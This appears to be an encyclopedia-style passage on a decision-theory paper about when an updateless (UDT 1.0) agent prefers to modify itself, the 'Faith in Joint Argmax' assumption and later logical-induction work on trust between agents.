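| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action is best" as from the best action it can name |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent can trust a later decision without knowing what that decision will be, which was the point of the Vingean Principle. The theorem allows ties, so the agent could still modify itself. The theorem also uses only the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong.

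The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches and describes their weaknesses. Faith in Joint Argmax is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations, which risks the paradoxes that Christiano and Yudkowsky's framework was meant to avoid. These agents still judge actions by conditioning on them, so nothing in the theorems would make them cross the bridge.

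Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to extend the results to agents that are uncertain about logic. The main difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would be enough to prove a theorem.

Later work has taken up parts of this problem. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski writes that Garrabrant was excited by the idea of improving the theorems by letting separate instances of the same agent communicate. Demski soon felt that a proof along these lines should be possible, but did not work on it seriously for some time. MATS's researcher profile *Abram Demski* describes the related question of when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress in science and philosophy and the other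 represents the progress of AI.
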